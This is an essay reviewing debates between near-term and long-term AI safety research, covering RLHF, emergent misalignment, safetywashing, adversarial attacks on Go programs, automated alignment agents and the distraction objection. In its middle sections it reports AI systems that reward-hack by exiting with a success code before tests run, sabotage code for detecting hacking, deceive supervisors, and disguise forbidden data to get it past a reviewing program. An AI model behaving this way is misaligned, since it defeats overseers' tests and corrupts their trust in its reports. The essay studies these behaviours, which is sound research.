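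The labels fit the study of biased decisions worst. Suppose a lending program wrongly refuses a mortgage to one of two families with the same income, and the bank scraps the program a year later. The other family buys a house for $200,000. If its value rises by 3% a year, it will be worth about $485,000 after thirty years, and that family's children may inherit it. The program was a present-day system with an ordinary fault, but the effect outlasted it by decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such questions because they associate long-term effects with advanced AI. A sceptic could fairly object that the two are not equally long-term, since thirty years is short compared with extinction, which is permanent. That is a good reason to treat time as a matter of degree.

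Reward hacking is hard to place for a different reason. A language model asked for a program that passes a set of tests may write one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. An engineer might run an experiment to look for this fault because customers will soon rely on the code. Someone else might run the same experiment to learn whether more capable models will cheat in more dangerous ways. Their papers could be hard to tell apart, even though one author thinks of the work as short-term and the other as long-term.

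A defender of the labels could define them by capability alone. Three of the projects would then be short-term and the theorems long-term, with no borderline cases among the four. This definition is consistent and useful for asking which systems a researcher can experiment on. But a reader can't infer from the label "short-term" in this sense that a project's effects will be soon, certain or small.

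### The neglected middle

Parson and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), thought there was much less research on the middle of the ranges of capability and time than on either end. By the middle, they meant a period in which AI might transform societies while staying mostly under human control. If capability and time are matters of degree, one would expect plenty of research there.

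The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* gives a reason to study the effects of AI 5 to 15 years away, which might be close enough to foresee and distant enough to change. It cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are obvious it is often too late to change them. Work on present harms tends to come after a scandal, such as the discovery of racial bias in software that rated prisoners for parole, while work on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide decisions today.

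Baum was less sure that the middle would appeal to both camps. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), he considers that it could be a "dead zone", too uncertain for people who care about present AI and too insignificant for people who care about superintelligence. Autonomous weapons are one of his more promising examples of a topic that could interest both. Critics of present weapons ask whether the software can tell a soldier from a civilian. Medium-term software might be able to, which gives those critics a reason to follow it, and people concerned with the long term have a reason to fear the arms race it could contribute to. Institutions are another example, because they can last for decades. The UN Security Council still has the five permanent members it acquired after the Second World War, and bodies that governments set up for today's AI could still be governing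 it when much more capable systems arrive.

Baum also shows that the labels can mislead about dates. The US Air Force plans to fly its B-52H bombers, which date from the 1960s, through the 2050s. If engineers installed today's algorithms in these planes, "near-term" AI could still be in service after "long-term" AI had arrived.

### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the most extreme outcomes need not come from the most capable systems. An existential catastrophe is one that causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can never recover. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically through the actions of a superintelligence like the one in the paperclip thought experiment. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken society until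 a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, and governments, too busy with problems at home to cooperate, drift into war. No superintelligence is involved, and a healthier society might have survived the blackout.

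If she is right, some work on surveillance, manipulation and unemployment is research on existential risk. The study of biased lending might be too, if the resentment it documents is part of what weakens society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) develops a related scenario in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. It points out that in 2002 Bostrom described a slow erosion of human values as an existential risk. He added that near-term choices might determine whether it happened.

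The argument is weak on whether the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. But the pandemic is better evidence that a shock can spread than that the damage can't be undone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation is still not existential if people survive and can rebuild.

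Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out that people notice what is happening to them and respond by organising, striking and voting.

Whether continuing harms lead to collapse depends on how quickly society can repair the damage. Suppose AI does 2 units of new damage each year, society repairs 20% of the existing damage each year, and collapse comes at 15 units. Damage then levels off at 2 / 0.2 = 10, and there is no collapse however long the harms continue. But if the damage weakens courts and newspapers so much that repair falls to 10%, the total rises towards 2 / 0.1 = 20 and passes 15 within seven years. Kasirzadeh expects the capacity for repair to decline, and Jedlička thinks she has left out much of what could sustain it, but neither has measured it. Jedlička is not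 entirely reassured by the prospect of resistance either, because he thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could be among the worst disruptions.

Kasirzadeh concludes that research on how social harms compound deserves as much attention as research on the failures of a superintelligence. She makes a good case for doing some research on compounding harms, but justifying equal attention would require some idea of how likely each kind of catastrophe is.

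### Extreme and uncertain

The best defence of the old labels is that the four dimensions tend to go together. Researchers who want to prevent the largest possible harm usually have to study something speculative, while those who want solid evidence usually have to study a smaller harm. Prunkl and Whittlestone concede this and suggest that the tension between scale and evidence may be a central cause of the division.

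Some of the tension may be a result of selection. Few people would dispute the importance of a danger that was both certain and enormous, and few researchers study one that is both doubtful and minor. The dangers left to argue about are therefore mostly either likely but limited in scale, or large but uncertain.

Expert opinion suggests that the association is looser than the labels imply. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate the severity of 24 risks over the next five years on a single scale. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments took no new precautions. False information, usually a "short-term" topic, was among the five most severe, alongside dangerous AI capabilities. Inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even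 with practical precautions.

These figures are averages of opinion, and the bar for "catastrophic" was low. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. The other main threshold was a million deaths, about one eight-thousandth of the world's population. The tension is much stronger for extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, and there is no past case to check that number against.

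The defence therefore works for the X-ray tests and the theorems, which are at opposite ends of the range. But the distinction it supports is between well-established and speculative problems, which is only loosely related to time. A funder who insists on well-established problems should reject the theorems, but should also hesitate to fund a study of how biased lending will affect the borrowers' grandchildren, even though the lending program is already in use.

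## Whether safety work on present systems carries over to much more capable ones

Suppose a company's coding model sometimes cheats by editing the tests that its programs have to pass. Engineers retrain it, run it a few thousand times and see no more cheating. Three years later, the company has a far more capable model. How useful the earlier work is then depends on whether the new model also tends to cheat, whether the same retraining would stop it, and whether a few thousand clean runs would still be good evidence that it had stopped. The new model might still cheat but not respond to the retraining, or the retraining might work but the clean runs might no longer be enough to show it.

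The shared-aim argument depends on much of the safety work on present systems carrying over to far more capable ones. If none of it did, that work would protect the people who use today's systems but do nothing to make superintelligence safer.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

In 2019, interviewers asked several researchers why they were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson all expected capability to grow without a sudden jump. Shah argued that if systems go from twice human ability to three times and then four, they will probably fail in ways that don't kill everyone before they fail in ways that do, and people will learn from the early failures. He said he would worry if companies had systems at twice human ability for a few months and then somebody deployed one at ten thousand times.

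Hanson, an economist, based his expectation on the history of invention. Locomotives, for example, gained most of their speed and efficiency through many small changes rather than a few large ones. Christiano drew on his own research, where problems that aren't solved in the first few attempts are often solved after ten years of work, so he didn't infer much from how hard AI safety looks now.

This argument requires both gradual growth and developers who repair the cause of each failure instead of hiding the symptom and releasing the system again. Shah expected developers to make these repairs, while MIRI's researchers tended to expect that they wouldn't and that progress would be faster. Gleave shared some of this worry because he thought AI researchers cared more about flashy results than about reliable systems. Shah's optimism was only relative, since he put the chance that AI would be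 safe without extra intervention at about 90%.

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky makes the case for doubting that safety work on present systems will carry over. He wishes AI safety were like car safety, where crash tests predict real crashes fairly well and a missed fault usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. He gives four reasons why AI may be different.

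Holden Karnofsky names one reason that AI safety seems hard to measure after Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals failed drug tests, and who turned out to have run an unusually sophisticated doping programme. If engineers catch fewer lies after retraining a model, it may have become more honest, or it may have become better at lying or at judging when it would be caught. Another reason is named after King Lear, who divided his kingdom according to how his daughters behaved while he still had power over them. Engineers similarly can't safely test what an AI system does when it has a real opportunity to take control.

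If an engineer runs a model 3,000 times and it never misbehaves, she can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000, because a model that misbehaved at that rate would produce 3,000 clean runs only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can recognise a test and has a reason to behave well in one, she would learn little more from three million clean runs than from 3,000.

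The other two reasons are about studying systems that don't exist yet. When Karnofsky wrote, hardly any systems deceived their supervisors in the way he feared, so he compared safety research to studying human medicine using only lab mice. He thought this obstacle was temporary and wanted researchers to build models that deceived in this way on purpose. He compared systems far beyond human ability to first contact with extraterrestrials. Such systems might coordinate so well that people couldn't use one to supervise another, or rearrange their own workings to mislead anyone who inspected them.

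The Lance Armstrong and King Lear objections are about assurance, since engineers could have a method that works and still be unable to tell. The lab-mice objection is that present systems may not have the problem at all. It has lost much of its force because researchers can now produce and study deceptive models. No experiment on present systems can answer the first-contact objection, though experiments can show how well methods have kept working across smaller increases in capability.

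### From backflips to chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of a method that carried over to much more capable systems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed it for modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train systems on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as a good backflip.

A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, called the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that fits these choices. If the scores in clip A add up to R_A and those in clip B to R_B, the reward model predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

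e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. If people keep choosing B, training raises B's score and lowers A's. Meanwhile, the system adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores from the reward model, and people compare new clips as the behaviour changes.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. On a set of simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons gave results close to those from training on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, with more mixed results. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, so the method made some progress on the scalable oversight problem from the 2016 list. It also produced a new version of reward hacking. OpenAI reported that a simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so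 that it only appeared to grasp it.

Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used the method on GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. People compared written answers instead of clips. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later models used far more feedback. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report over 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat and roughly 300,000 preference pairs for the open model Tülu 3.

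The method carried over from a hopping robot to systems that write essays and software. This is good evidence for the continuity view, and theorising about superintelligence in 2017 could not have produced it. But in both settings people could usually tell which result was better. If they can't tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one, their choices will reward both, and the hovering hand shows that people can be fooled even on simple tasks.

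In 2026, training on human preferences helps make models follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests, but it doesn't ensure that they always behave well. Anthropic scored its released model Claude Opus 4.8 with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to draw out misbehaviour, and reported that the model had closed 72% of the gap to a perfect score across ten kinds of failure. That result reflects all of Anthropic's alignment training, and preference comparisons are only part of it. The company had also recently learned that Claude can cheat in research tasks by extracting test answers from a remote server.

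### Narrow faults that spread

Long-term researchers have worried for years that training could give a system a goal nobody intended. Betley and colleagues came across a small version of this in 2025, and *Nature* published their results in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security hole.

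After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, it misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, against none for the original GPT-4o. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. Since the insecure code was identical in both cases, the trait that spread was apparently something like bad intent towards the user. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

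Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a model can become broadly misaligned without being trained on bad code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers.

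Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models for patterns of activity that had grown stronger. The most important one is active when the original model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, including their other behaviors.

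This pattern was already stronger when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score from ordinary questions was still 0%. In that range, a developer who relied on the questions would have been falsely reassured, but would have had a warning from looking inside the model. This only shows that inspection can help when a model isn't trying to hide anything from the people inspecting it.

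The examples so far used data that researchers had deliberately made bad. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested a setup closer to real training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to make the program exit with a success code before the tests ran.

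Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other misbehaviour. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Further training on human feedback, a standard safety method, made it behave well in ordinary chats, the easiest test, but left it misaligned in some agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better, reducing the misalignment by 75–90% even though the model went on cheating. Apparently, it no longer learned from cheating that it was the kind of system that breaks rules.

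Misbehavior spread less when Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. Both results show that training a model to cheat on code can lead to other kinds of misbehavior, though the extent differed.

Both experiments link an everyday engineering fault to something long-term researchers fear, so they support the view that the problem carries over. A company that stops its coding model from faking test results may also prevent broader misbehaviour. However, neither experiment shows how the fault would develop in a much more capable model.

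### Later attempts to reproduce the effect

The widest comparison so far is a benchmark called EMERGE. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight openly available models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model whose rate of deception rises from 50% to 70% scores 0.4, because that rise is 40% of the largest rise possible. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, which suggests that the bad answers caused the change.

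The averages ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Deception rose in all eight models, though only negligibly in the Qwen model. The Ministral model lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its high score may reflect incompetence rather than deception. The Qwen model has an unusual design, and the training method left much of its network unchanged, which may explain its low score.

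Training on insecure code changed the models surprisingly little. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions was 0.00 afterwards, although discrimination had increased. This shows that the most famous example of the effect is not easy to produce in every model, but it doesn't refute the result for GPT-4o, because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, with one set of training settings.

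Researchers also disagree about whether the effect worsens with model size, which matters most for carry-over. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both from model families above 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of the effect. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but the largest model in EMERGE had 70 billion parameters, so the two studies may be describing different parts of the same curve. If severity keeps rising with size, the problem will carry over to more capable models and get worse. However, the two newest models in EMERGE were the least affected.

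The evidence on remedies is more encouraging, though not all of it is solid. *Overtrained* found that models usually master the narrow task before they become misaligned, so in most cases developers can stop training early and keep over 90% of the task performance. Wang and colleagues reduced a GPT-4o model's misalignment score to 0.1% with just 120 examples of secure code.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then realigned it with only 40 examples of safe advice. A second round of training on risky advice seemed to have no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. A method that depends on something as superficial as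 answer length is unlikely to carry over to other models, including much more capable ones.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers have mostly found these effects by accident, with different data and training settings. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) makes this criticism and asks whether the spread is unexpected, given which examples the original model already treats as similar. If researchers could predict the spread before training, they would have better grounds for predictions about models nobody has built yet.

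### Safety scores that follow capability

Companies often cite higher scores on safety benchmarks as evidence of progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of that progress comes from safety work and how much would have come from building a more capable model anyway.

They first gave each model a capability score, which is the weighted combination of its results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics that accounts for the most variation between models. For the 26 chat models they studied, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable model is always the safer one, according to the benchmark. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse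 on it.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Doesn't repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
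| TAP jailbreaks | Resists attacks that another model writes and refines | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated with capability roughly as closely as the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance exams correlate with each other. Those sections have a correlation of 81.5%, and people regard them as testing much the same thing. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

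The choice of measure alone can make a more capable model look safer. Suppose one weather forecaster says "90%" every day and is right 90% of the time, while another says "60%" and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, adds a term that depends on how often the forecaster is wrong. This term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first forecaster and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, and lower is better. The second forecaster therefore looks less trustworthy, but is only less knowledgeable. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration alone.

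Where these figures show a strong positive correlation, the fault will probably shrink as models improve, so a researcher who wants to help with future systems should work on something else. But the benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. TruthfulQA tests whether a model can identify popular beliefs that are false, but a model that can do this can still lie, so a high score gives little assurance about a system that has a reason to deceive.

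The negative correlations point to problems that seem to carry over. Sycophancy was worse in more capable models, and general progress did not protect them from jailbreaks. Both problems affect products people already use, and both are natural starting points for someone worried about more capable systems. This supports the shared-aim argument, but only for research on problems that persist as capability increases.

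A correlation across models is still weak evidence about cause. The models were all released by 2024, and the most capable are far behind today's. Developers may since have put more work into the benchmarks where models did badly. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that researchers check again as training techniques change.

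They also distrust verbal arguments about which problems will go away. One of their examples is the claim that a superintelligence could not fall for a trivial trick, because if it did, it wouldn't be a superintelligence. Go programs allow a limited test of that claim, because they have been better than any human player for years.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, attacked one of the strongest of these programs, KataGo, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Amateurs can beat the second program, so its wins did not come from playing Go well.

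The attacking program let some of its stones be surrounded, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring around them, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until too late and lost the whole group. Human players can recognise the threat and can learn to use the method. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, used it to win 14 out of 15 games against a superhuman program without computer help during play.

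KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training the program against a series of new attackers, and changing the type of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but a newly trained attacker won 91% of its games against the version with KataGo's own defence, and new attackers also won most games against the other two. Most of the new attackers used variations on the ring.

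This is the best evidence that adversarial weakness remains a problem in more capable systems. It appeared in small image classifiers and was still present in a system far better than people at its task. Training on the attacks, the usual defense, blocked particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. The system's thousands of wins against strong opponents were no assurance that it could beat an opponent looking for a weakness.

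Go should have been an easy case, because the rules are fixed and it is obvious who won. But KataGo only plays Go, and it learned by playing against itself, so it had met very few opponents as strange as these. A general system that could reason about its own mistakes might notice the ring, but nobody has shown that it would notice every other trick.

### AI systems that do the safety research

If people can't improve safety methods as fast as companies improve AI, perhaps AI systems can do some of the work. Chen and colleagues tested this with agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten faults: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature,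 proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared the results.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. A method that raises a model's honesty from 60% to 90% scores (90 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 75%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to improve the geometric mean of its benchmark scores, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. The rules prohibited training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

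The best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that a single good score is not reliable assurance.

For seven of the faults, 28 human safety researchers supplied 30 ideas. They averaged 2.5 years' experience and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement, while the human ideas averaged 20%. This comparison overstates the gap, since Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

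Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The human researchers proposed each method once, with no chance to see its score and revise it, whereas the agents could do so all day. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the top score among many noisy measurements is usually inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a typical error of 5 points, the top score would be about 13 points too high. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without failing the check on general abilities, and a second attempt might have fixed some of those ideas. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can find many promising methods, which people can then refine.

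The most useful result on carry-over is that the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used, though this is a small increase in size. The original models had roughly two to seven billion parameters, and even the larger ones are small by current standards.

Another experiment came closer to the long-term problem because the model doing the safety work was less capable than the one it was trying to improve. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of about 2,400 examples that achieved 65% of the possible improvement, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet was trying to raise the score on the same Petri audits that the researchers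 used to measure success, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

In this experiment, the researchers took some precautions against the Lance Armstrong problem. They rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test, and they searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating by the agents, which they confirmed in 39 (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, a tactic one described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others had disguised forbidden training data to try to get it past the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the search worked partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

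The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures. This is more accurate than the broader title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, because the agents need a benchmark to work towards. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, and that some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow.

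Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem closer to supervising a superintelligence. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they asked the agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision, and they report that the agents outperformed human researchers. The weak model stands in for people supervising a system smarter than they are, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the work as preparation for that situation. However, the experimenters can judge the strong model's answers, and nobody will be able to do that with a superintelligence.

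Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry more about whether developers can tell that a system is safe than about the methods for making it safe. They assume for the sake of argument that the AI agents doing alignment research aren't sabotaging it. Important parts of the research would still have no clear test of success, such as judging whether the evidence makes a convincing case that the next system is safe. Agents could make systematic mistakes in that work that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then release a misaligned system believing they had aligned it, whereas if the research had failed outright, they would at least know they had no solution.

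## Whether the two agendas compete for attention, money and researchers

Some safety work on present systems will help with much more capable ones, but a good deal of it won't, so funders have to decide how much of each kind to fund. According to the shared-aim argument, progress on one agenda does not hold back the other. Many critics, most of them in AI ethics, think that talk of future catastrophe does harm the people whom AI is hurting now. This is usually called the distraction objection.

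### The objection

An early version of this argument appeared in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, by Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, and the law professor Ryan Calo. It came out of four White House workshops on AI that the two had helped to organise in 2016. The paper argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. The blind spot was the lack of agreed methods for assessing how such systems affect people over time. In the New York Times that year, Crawford wrote that worries about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and inspired many conferences, while developers were building racism and sexism into software that sorts people at work and in court.

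Roytburg and Miller describe, without taking a side, the objection that attention to long-term AI risk leads to "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until people have dealt with a danger that may never arrive. Suppose a parliamentary committee has one afternoon to hear about AI and fills it with witnesses on human extinction. A woman whose disability payments stopped because a program misread her file doesn't get to speak, though she can document her loss, somebody is responsible for it, and the committee could propose a remedy that week. The witnesses who do speak can't show that a year's delay in preparing for superintelligence would harm anyone.

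*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 Nature editorial, argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine leads countries to race to develop it, which brings tech companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also objected that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about general AI by writing that many experts had been warning of present harms for years. They urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science".

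Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the ambition to build AI with general intelligence to a group of ideologies that they say descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for products that hurt marginalised people and concentrate power. They also argue that engineers can't properly test the safety of a system with no defined task, as they can for one with a specific application. On this view, research on making superintelligence safe is worse than a distraction, because it makes the attempt to build it look respectable. MIRI also wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, though it shares almost none of these premises.

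The claim that talk of extinction shifts attention and the claim that it benefits companies need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other.

### Replies from the long-term side

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered the Nature editorial in *Big bang, low bar* with a rule from risk management. The more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the booster seals on the space shuttle Challenger fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded the next day, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the figure at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every ten million flights, and Price treats that rate as a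 very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole human species.

Price argues that anyone who wants to set aside the danger of an AI catastrophe needs extremely strong evidence, and that Nature's editors can't have had it. He doesn't claim to know whether AI will cause one. He accepts that his rule would forbid almost everything if people applied it to every imaginable disaster, but he thinks this objection doesn't apply to AI, because serious researchers give probabilities of catastrophe that are far from tiny.

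The rule is a good reason to study the danger, but it doesn't answer the distraction objection. People can use it to decide whether to take a risk seriously, but not how much time or money to spend on it. Crawford and Calo could accept the rule and still think superintelligence gets too much of both. Price recommends attending to both kinds of risk, as do Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Most people would agree, but a committee with only one afternoon would still have to decide how to divide it.

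Part of the quarrel comes from confusing the size of a risk with the political effects of talking about it. Suppose a company that sells bottled water warns a town about lead in its pipes. Residents have good reason to ask whether the company is advertising the danger for profit, but they would have to test the water to find out whether it contains lead, and the test wouldn't show whether the scare will take money away from the town's schools. Similarly, evidence that AI companies profit from talk of extinction has little bearing on how likely extinction is, and a high probability of extinction wouldn't show that the talk is harmless. Some critics reject this distinction because they think choosing which risks to measure is already a political act.

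The evidence about companies' motives is mixed. Nature's account fits the chief executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement fairly well. It fits the open letter of March 2023 less well, because the signatories called for a temporary halt to development, though a halt could benefit a competitor who was behind.

The claim about attention is easier to test, but it takes more than the observation that attention is limited. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories a month about AI, all on present harms. Then extinction becomes news and takes 30% of the coverage. If the total stays at 100, present harms lose 30 stories. If the drama draws in new readers and the total rises to 150, present harms get 105 stories, five more than before. When extinction takes a share s of the coverage, present harms come out ahead if the total grows by a factor of more than

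1 / (1 − s)

For a share of 30%, that is about 1.43. Both sides tend to assume an answer about this growth instead of measuring it.

### What alarming headlines do to other worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the quality of writing would be similar across groups.

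Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the headlines had no effect.

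| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

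The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment, the headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm. In the third, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

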